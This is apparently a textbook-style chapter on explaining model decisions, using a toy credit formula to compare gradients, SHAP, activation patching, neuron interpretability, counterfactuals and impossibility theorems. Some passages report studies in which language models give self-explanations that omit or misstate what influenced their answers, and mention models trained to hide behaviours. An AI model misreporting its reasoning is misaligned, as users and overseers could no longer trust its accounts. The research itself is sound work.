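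If the bank's formula accepted any value between 0 and 1 for each feature, its slopes at the applicant's input would be 30 + 20L = 50 for income, 10 + 20H = 10 for debt and 10 for area. These three numbers are the gradient. Training a neural network already requires gradients, so the same software can produce an explanation with little extra computation. According to Zhang and colleagues, this takes one or a few forward and backward passes through the network, while methods that edit the input need at least one run per feature. An image of 224 by 224 pixels would need more than 50,000 runs.

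A saliency map shades each pixel by the size of its slope. These maps tend to be speckled because neighbouring pixels can have very different slopes. A variant called SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their maps.

Slopes can also miss a feature that mattered. Suppose a model gives more points for income up to €60,000 and none beyond that. For an applicant who earns €80,000, the slope for income is zero, although the income may be the reason for the approval. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoid this by measuring the slope all the way from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

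IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ on the straight line from x′ to x

Here f is the model's score. With a baseline income of zero, income's attribution is the total number of points it adds to the score as it rises from zero to €60,000. The attributions for all features add up to the difference between f(x) and f(x′).

The result depends on the baseline. For the rejected applicant, a baseline of 000 gives low debt 10 points and the other features zero, because the applicant's income and address match the baseline's. A baseline of 111 gives income −50, area −10 and debt zero. Only the second result helps someone who wants to know why they were ten points short. For images, analysts often use an all-black picture as the baseline, so a black pixel always scores zero, even when the model relies on that pixel being black.

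Grad-CAM works on image networks whose later layers produce maps, which are coarse grids showing where in the image each learned pattern occurs. It averages the gradient of the output over each map to get a weight for that map. It then adds the weighted maps, keeps the positive values and stretches the result over the image as a heatmap. In a common network design, the grid has 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224 by 224 pixel image. The heatmap can show that the network relied on the region around a dog's head, but not whether it used the ears or the collar.

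Gradient methods can explain a model's score but not the decision based on it. The bank's decision changes from reject to approve at 40 points and stays the same everywhere else, so its gradient is zero for almost every applicant. The gradient of any decision tree is also zero almost everywhere, because the tree's output changes only at the cut-offs.

Gradient methods and methods that only query the model are more alike than they look. Zhang and colleagues report that eight well-known methods, including LIME, SHAP, plain gradients and integrated gradients, all amount to fitting a simple model near the case being explained. They differ in which nearby inputs they consider and how they measure the error of the fit. These differences help explain why two methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction even when neither contains a mistake.

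### Two ways to compute the same Shapley values

Gradients don't help explain ensembles of decision trees, which are common models for tabular data such as credit files. Analysts usually explain these models with Shapley values, which assign each feature a share of the difference between a case's score and the average score. They can calculate Shapley values with either a model-agnostic or a model-specific method.

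Suppose the method compares the rejected applicant with a reference dataset made up of the eight equally common inputs. The Shapley value of income for that applicant is then −22.5 points. Someone who can only query the model can estimate this number by sampling. They pick a reference case and an order of the features at random, change the features one by one to the applicant's values, and note how far the score moves when income changes. Each draw gives 0, −30 or −50. The average of 100 draws is typically off by about 2.3 points, and the average of 10,000 by about 0.23, so one more decimal place takes a hundred times as many queries. KernelSHAP is more efficient. It samples subsets of features and fits a weighted linear formula to the results, but its estimates also vary from run to run unless there are few enough features to try every subset.

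TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues developed for tree ensembles, uses the structure of the trees instead. Each leaf of a tree depends only on the few tests that lead to it, so the algorithm can calculate exactly how much each feature contributes to reaching that leaf and add up these contributions across the leaves. A tree with eight leaves can represent the bank's formula, and for that tree the algorithm returns −22.5 every time.

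A more realistic model might have 500 trees, each with six levels of tests and 64 leaves. With 100 reference cases and 2,000 sampled subsets, the sampling method makes 200,000 predictions of 3,000 tests each, or 600 million tests in total. The tree method does roughly one short calculation for each pair of leaf and reference case, or about 3.2 million calculations, and has no sampling error.

TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP agree only if they use the same reference dataset. Another version of TreeSHAP uses the number of training examples that went down each branch instead of a reference dataset. Its results can differ from KernelSHAP's no matter how many samples KernelSHAP draws, because it calculates a slightly different quantity. Two reports may therefore give different SHAP values for the same applicant even though the software worked correctly in both cases.

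The exact method also relies on unrealistic inputs. In the six-input town, a sampling method would query the model about 001 and 011, which never occur there. TreeSHAP makes no queries, but its calculation uses the scores the tree would give those two inputs.

### Switching parts off and replacing them

For language models, the main model-specific approach is component attribution. These models process text in dozens of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and thousands of neurons, which each output a number called an activation. Researchers alter these parts and measure how the output changes.

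The simplest intervention, ablation, replaces the output of one part of the model with zero or with its average. Patching replaces it with the same part's output from another run. A researcher might run a model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", then copy one neuron's activation from the first run into the second. If the answer moves towards Paris, that neuron carries information about the country.

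Ablation and patching can give opposite impressions of the same terms in the bank's formula. Applicant 110 has the same debt and address as the rejected applicant but a high income, and scores 80. Switching off the 30H term lowers that score to 50, and switching off the 20HL term lowers it to 60. The bank still approves in both cases, so ablating single terms suggests that neither matters to the decision. Patching starts from the rejected applicant's score of 30. Inserting applicant 110's 30H term raises it to 60, and inserting the 20HL term raises it to 50, so the bank would approve with either one. A researcher who used only one of the two interventions would miss that either term is enough for approval but not necessary for it.

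Patching also creates internal states that no input can produce. For example, it can leave an applicant with the 20 points for combining a high income with low debt but without the 30 points for a high income. Shuffling an applicant's features has the same fault, but it creates impossible combinations of features rather than of values inside the model.

Testing every part of a large model takes one run per part. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the parts in a few passes, but the estimates are somewhat less accurate.

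Attribution graphs show how parts of a model's internal activity contribute to one another and to its output. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, presented the technique in March 2025. Its researchers first train a second network to re-express the model's activity as "features", patterns that each correspond to a recognisable concept. (These are internal to the model, unlike the features of a loan application.) For one prompt, they then draw a graph in which each arrow shows how much one active feature contributed to another, from the words of the prompt to the output, and remove the weak arrows. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that when Claude completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the network already represented the word "rabbit" at the line break, before Claude began the second line. The researchers had expected a rhyme to appear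 only at the end.

Such a graph is a local explanation because it covers one prompt. It also describes the second network's version of the model, so it leaves out whatever that network fails to reproduce. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams got different sets of features from the same model, and that a feature that seemed to represent "God" could respond to text with no logical connection to religion.

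### Whether single neurons are usable units

Researchers turned to learned features because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence and that the neuron detects V-shapes. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company specialising in interpreting neural networks, and had helped establish the view the essay rejects.

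In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. By this count, roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these shares depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what qualifies as "one thing".

A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the two figures are not directly comparable. For a fairer comparison, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata re-examined the 2023 model, GPT-2 XL, and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The model had not changed, so better tools or a more generous definition must account for the rise.

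In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed the essay with experiments on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in every run. The model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on a small share of strong activations. AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. A second model, given only the description, judged whether the neuron would respond to a passage. Its judgments were 95% accurate when the alternative was random text.

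In a harder test, the second model had to simulate a neuron's strong activations word by word. Tigges and colleagues switched the neuron off and put the simulated values in its place. This repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could repair, so the descriptions missed about a quarter of what the neurons contribute, even at the strong activations, which are the easiest to describe. Some neurons had several unrelated functions.

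In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in unrelated text about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so one readable neuron rarely explains an answer completely.

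IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay's definition of a single meaning too loose and did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. The Hindustan Times reports another objection from Nanda, which is harder to answer with better statistics. Even if every neuron has a clear main function, a combination of harmless-looking neurons could do something harmful, and nobody can guarantee that they have found every such combination.

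Neurons are already useful for some tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text and to find hidden behaviours in modified models. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues traced circuits through plain neurons, so they didn't need a second network and avoided the errors it would introduce.

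Knowing what is active inside a model does not always help to predict its behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with thousands of real conversations in which a model had done something unexpected. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the function's parameters had neutral names instead of "max" and "min". AI agents read a conversation and a proposed edit of this kind, then estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that describe a model's activations.

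None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two main models tested, with predictor agents from three companies. The tools' outputs usually included both the edited concept and the behaviour, but a judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a model to hide a specific behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching and other interventions because an agent that could intervene could have run the experiment instead of predicting its result. Their result is therefore evidence against reading activations for this purpose, but it does not show whether changing them would help.

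### Reasons a language model gives for its own answer

Suppose the bank replaced its formula with a language model that reads applications and writes a paragraph of reasons with each decision. LIME and SHAP derive their scores from how the model responds to edited inputs, and gradient methods derive theirs from its weights. The paragraph looks like a model-agnostic explanation because anyone can read it without access to the model, but it has no similar connection to the decision. It is another output of the same model and could itself need an explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for reasons can influence the decision, so the model might have decided differently if nobody had asked.

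Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, measured how often models disclose what changed their answers. They included a user's suggested answer with each question and told the model to end with a line naming any information it had relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. When the model had first given the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as influential if the model repeated that answer at most once in the four repeats, and as making no difference if it did so at least three times.

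Nine of eleven leading models credited only 1–31% of the suggestions that had influenced their answers. The other two, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5, credited 71% and 55% of them, but also credited 65% and 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. No model scored above 0.66 on a scale where guessing scores 0.50 and perfect disclosure scores 1.

Fine-tuning can make a model's self-explanations more faithful, but it requires access to the weights, whereas reading the explanations requires only the outputs. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on their own answers, with the last line corrected to match the result of the removal test. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.86, though it still made an error in about one response in six. A model trained instead to mention the influence in its step-by-step reasoning scored 0.74 there but only 0.50 in the final answer, which is the part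 users see.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, came to a more favourable result with a different test. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people, such as patients or employees, and asked for a yes/no prediction and an explanation. Five other models then predicted what the first model would answer for a similar person who differed in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

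Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model.

About nine tenths of this gain does not require a model to have special knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The remainder is small but consistent, and they take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own workings that unrelated models lack.

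They also counted explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer. These made up about 15% of the smallest model's explanations and 6% to 9% for most of the leading models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that it avoided active measures when the numbers were equal. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men.

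Zhou's and Mayne's results are compatible. An explanation can convey a model's usual criteria well enough to help with most similar cases and still omit the one influence that decided a particular case, which is what a rejected applicant is asking about.

When a model explains why it rejected a candidate, it can also misstate what the candidate's profile contains. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models choose between short profiles and state what a rejected profile lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the supposedly missing item was in the profile. When a complaint was accurate, Rastogi added the missing fact and asked again. In one of three sets of trials, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The other two sets showed no reliable difference, so it remains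 uncertain how often even an accurate complaint is the real reason for the rejection.

A bank might try to avoid these problems by computing SHAP scores and using a language model only to put them into words. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested this on credit decisions, among others. The two small models correctly stated whether a feature had helped or hurt the person in only 71–76% of cases, while larger models did much better. Across all the models, 86% of these errors involved presenting a feature that had helped as a reason for the unfavourable decision. In the credit data, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, but the models tended to describe it as a drawback because it sounds like one. The bank can catch these errors automatically by checking the text against the sign of each score.

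### Choosing between the two

A model-agnostic method still works after the model changes. If the bank replaced its trees with a neural network, it could keep using the same counterfactual search. But it would have to replace TreeSHAP with something like integrated gradients, and the new explanations would not be directly comparable with the old ones.

Some methods query the model on unrealistic inputs, which is a good reason to distrust them. Critics raise this objection against model-agnostic methods, but TreeSHAP and patching, which need the model's internals, have the same problem. Integrated gradients also needs internals, and it runs the model on half-darkened images. A counterfactual search needs only outputs and can be restricted to realistic inputs.

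Internal access helps most when someone has to rule out rare behaviour. Suppose the bank's model had thirty yes/no features and a hidden rule that rejected one particular combination. Someone who could only submit applications would need about half a billion attempts on average to find the rule, while someone reading the code might find it in an afternoon. In a neural network the rule would not be written out anywhere, and current methods for reading neurons could miss it, but an investigator would at least have the network's internals to examine.

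An outsider who needs gradients or activations also depends on the model's owner, who can stop supplying them. Without a copy of the model, the outsider cannot recompute them. The owner can cut off query access just as suddenly, but until then the outsider can choose which inputs to test. The applicant could find out with one more query whether an address in area A would have been enough.

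## Attributing a decision to the features of the input

The rejected applicant scored 30, and the average score across the eight possible inputs is 50. A feature attribution divides this 20-point gap among income, debt and area, while a counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to approval. The bank can compute both from the same model, and for this applicant they give quite different impressions of how much area mattered.

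### The Shapley value

The usual way to divide the gap is the Shapley value, which treats the features as players in a game and the score as their joint payoff. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953, and Lundberg and Lee based the software package SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) on it in 2017. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes Shapley values as the de facto standard for tabular data, which includes credit files.

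The rule needs a payoff for every group of features, including groups that leave some features out. Let v(S) be the average score when the features in group S have the applicant's values and the other features take their values from a reference dataset. To get one feature's Shapley value, add the features to the group one at a time, note how much v changes when this feature joins, and average that change over all possible orders. In symbols, with *d* features:

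φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain feature *i*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. With three features, this share is 1/3 if S is empty or has two members, and 1/6 if S has one.

The reference dataset here is all eight inputs, weighted equally. Fixing some features at the applicant's values therefore means averaging the scores of the inputs that share those values.

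| Features fixed at the applicant's values | Matching inputs | v |
|---|---|---|
| none | all eight | 50 |
| low income | 000, 001, 010, 011 | 30 |
| low debt | 010, 011, 110, 111 | 60 |
| outside area A | 000, 010, 100, 110 | 45 |
| low income, low debt | 010, 011 | 35 |
| low income, outside area A | 000, 010 | 25 |
| low debt, outside area A | 010, 110 | 55 |
| all three | 010 | 30 |

Three features can join in six orders. Each order starts at 50 and ends at 30.

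| Order of joining | Income | Debt | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, area | 30 − 50 = −20 | 35 − 30 = +5 | 30 − 35 = −5 |
| income, area, debt | 30 − 50 = −20 | 30 − 25 = +5 | 25 − 30 = −5 |
| debt, income, area | 35 − 60 = −25 | 60 − 50 = +10 | 30 − 35 = −5 |
| debt, area, income | 30 − 55 = −25 | 60 − 50 = +10 | 55 − 60 = −5 |
| area, income, debt | 25 − 45 = −20 | 30 − 25 = +5 | 45 − 50 = −5 |
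| area, debt, income | 30 − 55 = −25 | 55 − 45 = +10 | 45 − 50 = −5 |
| **Average** | **−22.5** | **+7.5** | **−5** |

Compared with the average, the applicant's low income lowered the score by 22.5 points, the low debt raised it by 7.5, and the area lowered it by 5. Area contributes the same amount whatever order the features are added in, because it does not interact with the other features. Income lowers the score more when debt is added first, because the applicant then also loses the bonus for combining a high income with low debt.

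*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists four conditions, and only Shapley's rule meets all four. Efficiency requires the values to add up to the whole gap, as in −22.5 + 7.5 − 5 = −20. Symmetry requires two features to get the same value if they always change v by the same amount. A feature that never changes v must get zero. If a model is the sum of two parts, additivity requires a feature's value to be the sum of its values for the parts.

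Additivity lets us see how the rule divides the 20HL term between income and debt. This applicant gets no points from the term and the average input gets five, so the rule divides −5 points, assigning −7.5 to income and +2.5 to debt. Debt's share is positive even though the applicant never received the bonus, because low debt would have brought the bonus to anyone in the reference dataset with a high income.

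The number of groups doubles with every added feature. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact calculation is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast for every model.

The four conditions determine the values only after someone has chosen v. Part of that choice is which output to explain. SHAP users normally explain the score, as Günther and colleagues point out, but the bank could count approval as 1 and rejection as 0. Five of the eight inputs lead to approval, so the gap would be −0.625, and the values would be about −0.42 for income, +0.08 for debt and −0.29 for area. Area would then count 70% as much as income, compared with 22% when the bank explains the score. Another part of the choice is the reference dataset, which supplies the values that fill in for absent features, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026)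 explains.

### Removing a feature from a model that needs all of them

A credit model cannot score an application with a blank where the income should be, so removing a feature really means filling it in. There are two ways to do this:

Interventional: v(S) = average of b(x with the features outside S taken from a reference case), over all reference cases

Observational: v(S) = average of b over only those reference cases that match x on S

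*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) gives "marginal" as another name for the interventional version and uses "conditional" for the observational one. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two versions agree only if the features are independent, as they are among the eight equally common inputs.

The interventional and observational versions disagree in the six-input town, where nobody with a low income lives in area A. Suppose the bank there uses the rule "approve high incomes", which approves 67% of applicants. The interventional version attributes the whole rejection of applicant 010 to income and gives area zero. In the observational version, an address outside area A is evidence of a low income, because only 50% of applicants outside area A have a high income. Area therefore gets 50 − 67 = −17 percentage points if it joins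 before income, and zero if it joins after. The average is about −8, even though the rule doesn't use the address.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give an extreme case in which two yes/no features are always equal and the model uses only the first. The observational version gives each feature half the credit. Janzing and colleagues argue that only the interventional version describes the model. An algorithm's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations outside the computer, so the way to measure an input's effect is to set it and leave the others as they usually are. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by the observational version and used the interventional one as a convenient approximation, but on this argument the interventional version should have been the definition.

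Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, hold that the choice between the two kinds of Shapley value depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they fitted a logistic regression to loans from the online lender LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds. When they replaced the top-ranked features with their average values, one at a time, the predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly how much the output falls when the feature is replaced with its average. But the experiment does measure how this lender's model responds to different inputs, which is what an applicant would want to know.

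Their second experiment used gene activity in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The fitted model used a few genes from each correlated group, and the observational ranking found more of the 40. A biologist choosing genes to study next wants credit to spread to correlated genes, even those the model doesn't use.

Each version also has a practical drawback. The observational version requires estimating how the features depend on each other, which is difficult with many features. The interventional version requires scoring inputs that may not exist, such as 011 in the six-input town. Günther and colleagues report that practitioners mainly use the interventional version because it is much easier to estimate. It is also the better choice for someone contesting a rejection, because it gives no weight to features the model ignores.

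### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 to help people understand an automated decision, contest it or get a different one next time. Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021), in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, give their method as a search for the input *c* that minimises

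loss(b(c), desired outcome) + distance(x, c)

The first term is large while *c* gets the wrong outcome, and the second grows as *c* moves away from the actual input *x*. The distance is usually the sum of the changes in all features, each divided by that feature's typical spread in the data. Without this division, a change of €1,000 in income would outweigh any possible change in the number of credit cards.

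The rejected applicant has two valid one-feature counterfactuals: 110, with a high income and a score of 80, and 011, with an address in area A and a score of 40. If every yes/no feature counts the same, both are equally close, so the formula ranks them equally.

Besides closeness, researchers usually want a counterfactual to change few features and to describe a plausible person. Input 111 also gets the loan, but it changes a feature the applicant doesn't need to change. In the six-input town, the plausibility criterion would rule out 011, because nobody there has that combination. This would spare the applicant some unrealistic advice, but it would also remove the evidence an auditor would want to see that the model gives points for an address.

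The two counterfactuals also differ in margin. The one based on income exceeds the threshold by 40 points, while the one based on area exactly meets it. If the bank raised its threshold to 45 before the applicant reapplied, moving house would no longer help.

A counterfactual offers recourse only if the person can bring about the change. Singh and colleagues give the example of an applicant who would have got a loan without defaults in the previous five years, which nobody can alter afterwards. Ustun and colleagues therefore search over actions instead of inputs:

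minimise cost(a) such that b(x + a) = approve and a is in A(x)

Here A(x) contains the changes available to this person. Specifying A(x) and the costs requires knowledge that the model does not contain. For example, two employees with the same file may differ in whether they can ask for more hours.

Actions also have side effects, which Karimi and colleagues represent with a causal model. If the applicant has to borrow to move to area A, they no longer have low debt. The new input is 001, which scores 30, and the bank rejects the applicant again. If the applicant instead borrows the same amount for a course that leads to a better job, the new input is 100, which scores 50 and passes. A search that changes one feature and holds the others fixed would miss both results.

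Singh and colleagues asked 54 people to act as loan officers and rank three explanations for each of 15 customers. Participants ranked a specific action, such as paying off a car loan, first about half the time. They chose a general action, such as reducing debt, 26% of the time and a plain counterfactual, such as an income above $42,000, 24% of the time. Preferences varied with the customer and with whether the action seemed feasible. The study measured which explanations people preferred to give customers, but it did not follow anyone who acted on the advice.

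### Causes, advice and discrimination

The attribution of −22.5 to income describes the bank's formula. It does not mean that low earners fail to repay their loans, and it would be just as correct if the formula predicted repayment badly. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the algorithm, and their causal argument covers only the numbers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that attributions can be read as causal claims about the world only under certain assumptions about how the data arose. People rarely state these assumptions, and the assumptions hold even less often.

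The scores are also a poor guide to what an applicant should change. Moving to area A would add ten points, but the Shapley value for area is −5. It shows only half the effect of moving because it compares the applicant with a reference dataset in which half the cases are already in area A. An applicant who reads −5 might therefore expect a move to bring them only to 35 points and another rejection. Doubling the Shapley value gives the correct gain for area but not for income, where it gives 45 points. The real gain is 50 because income interacts with debt. Ranking the features by the size of their values also puts area last, as the global ranking of scores did.

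A feature can get a nonzero score even when no change to it could have altered the decision. Applicant 100's high income is enough for approval, whatever the debt and address. Yet if the bank attributes the approval rather than the score behind it, high debt and the address still get about −0.04 each. *The Explanation Game* (2025) compares SHAP scores with a logical definition of which features are relevant to a decision, and concludes that the scores can mislead. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) responds to such criticism with a new definition that avoids all the failure cases known at the time. If that definition holds up, the usual choice of v is at fault and Shapley's rule can be kept.

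An attribution is also not a test for discrimination. In the six-input town, the rule "approve high incomes" accepts everybody in area A and half of the people outside it, but the interventional score for the address is zero for every applicant because the rule does not use the address. Chen and colleagues suggest that the observational version could reveal such hidden dependence. They fitted a model that predicts death within five years without using body mass index, and the observational values still gave the index some importance because it correlates with waist size and other features in the model. But such a correlation may be harmless, and the score does not show whether it is. Someone who suspects that a lender treats two groups differently has to compare the decisions for the two groups.

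### Impossibility results

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that a better attribution method cannot close some of these gaps. The result applies to methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, and linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of models are the sums of the scores for each model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. For moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, such scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves.

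Suppose a bank's model scored people only on their exact income, and gave this applicant 30 points when the average was 50. A complete method would have to attribute −20 to income, because the model uses no other feature. An extra €1,000 might raise or lower this applicant's score, depending on how the model scores nearby incomes, but the attribution would be −20 in both cases.

The theorem applies only to features with many possible values and models flexible enough to change their behaviour near one case without changing the average. A linear model cannot do this, because its slope is the same everywhere. With a single yes/no feature that splits the reference dataset in half, the applicant can infer from an attribution of −20 that changing the feature would add exactly 40 to the score. The theorem establishes that a flexible class contains models with the same attributions and opposite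 behaviour, but not how often training produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, for instance by scoring the application with €1,000 more, which is good advice for a bank and for an auditor who can submit inputs.

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some continuous models, no attribution method has both of two properties. The first is that an attribution points in a direction that leads to a good enough outcome within the distance the person can move. The second is continuity, so that nearly identical people get nearly identical explanations. The theorem assumes neither completeness nor linearity.

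Their example is the function f(x) = x². Suppose someone wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. Below x = −0.75, only a move to the left achieves this, and above 0.75, only a move to the right. In between, either direction works. The attribution has to be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75, so if it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it indicates neither direction even though both work.

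Counterfactual explanations have the opposite problem. They always provide recourse when it exists, but they can change abruptly between similar inputs. If the rejected inputs form a disc, two people just either side of its centre are almost identical, but their nearest accepted inputs lie in opposite directions.

The theorem's conditions are mild. What counts as a good enough outcome must depend only on the model's outputs before and after the change, and there must be room to move further than the person's limit. Fokkema and colleagues expect the problem to arise with most models used in practice, including decision trees and neural networks. It may be somewhat less serious for credit data. If more income never lowers the score, everyone who needs a better score should move toward more income, and the conflict in the x² example cannot arise. Fokkema and colleagues also prove that the nearest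 counterfactual has both properties if the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted inputs contains only accepted inputs.

For other models, they would give up continuity rather than recourse, or return a set of options instead of one. With a set, the rejected applicant would receive both counterfactuals. Returning a set seems the most useful reply, because the theorem applies only to methods that must choose one direction.

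*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that a ranking of features can't be faithful, stable and complete at once if two of the features are strongly correlated. Equally accurate models can rely mainly on one or mainly on the other, so a ranking that is faithful to each model changes from model to model. It can avoid this only by leaving the two features unranked, which makes it incomplete. The proof takes four lines and has been verified in Lean, a proof-checking language. Averaging the attributions of many models makes the ranking stable but no longer faithful to any single model, so it is less useful to an applicant whom one particular model rejected.

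### Attribution in credit scoring

*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that lenders commonly use SHAP and LIME to explain their models. The attribution scores can inform the review of a rejection but do not by themselves make an explanation legally sufficient. Such explanations usually give only a few main reasons, so somebody has to turn the scores into a short list. For the rejected applicant, the list is income, then area, because those features lowered the applicant's score. Low debt raised it, so it does not belong on the list.

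The list depends on how the lender has coded the data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a hypothetical loan applicant whose age looks less important once the analyst groups ages into ranges, even though the classifier is the same. Categories cause a similar problem. Software often splits home ownership into four yes/no columns (mortgage, own, rent and other), and each may rank low on its own. Geng and colleagues add the contributions of such columns together before ranking.

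Their study tested whether language models can help write these explanations. They fitted a logistic regression and XGBoost, a widely used ensemble of decision trees, to 39,239 LendingClub loans with 24 features. They ranked the features for 500 test loans, by coefficient times value for the regression and by SHAP for XGBoost. They tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash first as translators and then as authors.

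The language models, acting as translators, received the ranked list and had to return it unchanged. They made one mistake in 3,000 outputs, when Claude replaced "Past 2 Years" with "Past 2 Months" in the name of a feature. The outputs contained only feature names, so this is strong evidence that the models can copy a list but little evidence that they can write a rejection letter. A letter must also state correctly whether each feature helped or hurt the applicant, and *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* found that small models often got this wrong.

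As authors, they received the borrower's data and the predicted probability of default, but no ranking of the features, and had to name the four most influential. The table gives the average share of their four choices that were also in the reference list's top four. Picking four of the 24 features at random would give an average of 0.17.

| Credit model | Prompt | GPT-4-turbo | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
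|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | no examples | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Logistic regression | two examples | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| XGBoost | no examples | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| XGBoost | two examples | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

Three of the six results without examples are clearly below chance, so the language models were not picking at random. Geng and colleagues think they probably relied on general ideas about credit risk, which did not match what these credit models used. Two worked examples helped most with the logistic regression, which applies the same coefficients to everybody, and less with XGBoost, where the important features vary more between borrowers. The examples were the borrowers with the highest and lowest predicted risk. For the regression, the lowest-risk borrower had a recorded income of $6 million.

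The disagreement is somewhat smaller than the low scores suggest. The 24 features include both the highest and the lowest value of the borrower's FICO score, a standard US credit rating, and the two differ by exactly four points for every borrower that Geng and colleagues show. The data also contain both a loan grade and a sub-grade. A credit model divides weight between such near-duplicates largely by accident, and a language model that named only one of each pair would score lower even though its answer was sensible.

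Geng and colleagues conclude that language models should put existing attributions into words rather than produce their own. The three they tested are no longer the most capable, but even a better language model could not tell from a borrower's file and a probability of default which features a particular lender's model used.

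## Attributing a decision to training examples

The attributions and counterfactuals for the rejected applicant take the bank's formula as given. But the bank fitted that formula to past loans, and different loans would have produced a different formula. Data attribution looks for the past cases that led to the model's decision. It might show that a few old defaults lowered the applicant's score, but it would not show whether income or address mattered.

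*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) contrasts this approach with heatmaps, which highlight the input words that mattered to a prediction. An influence score measures how much one training example affected one prediction, so the same past loan can matter a great deal for one applicant and hardly at all for another.

### Four past borrowers

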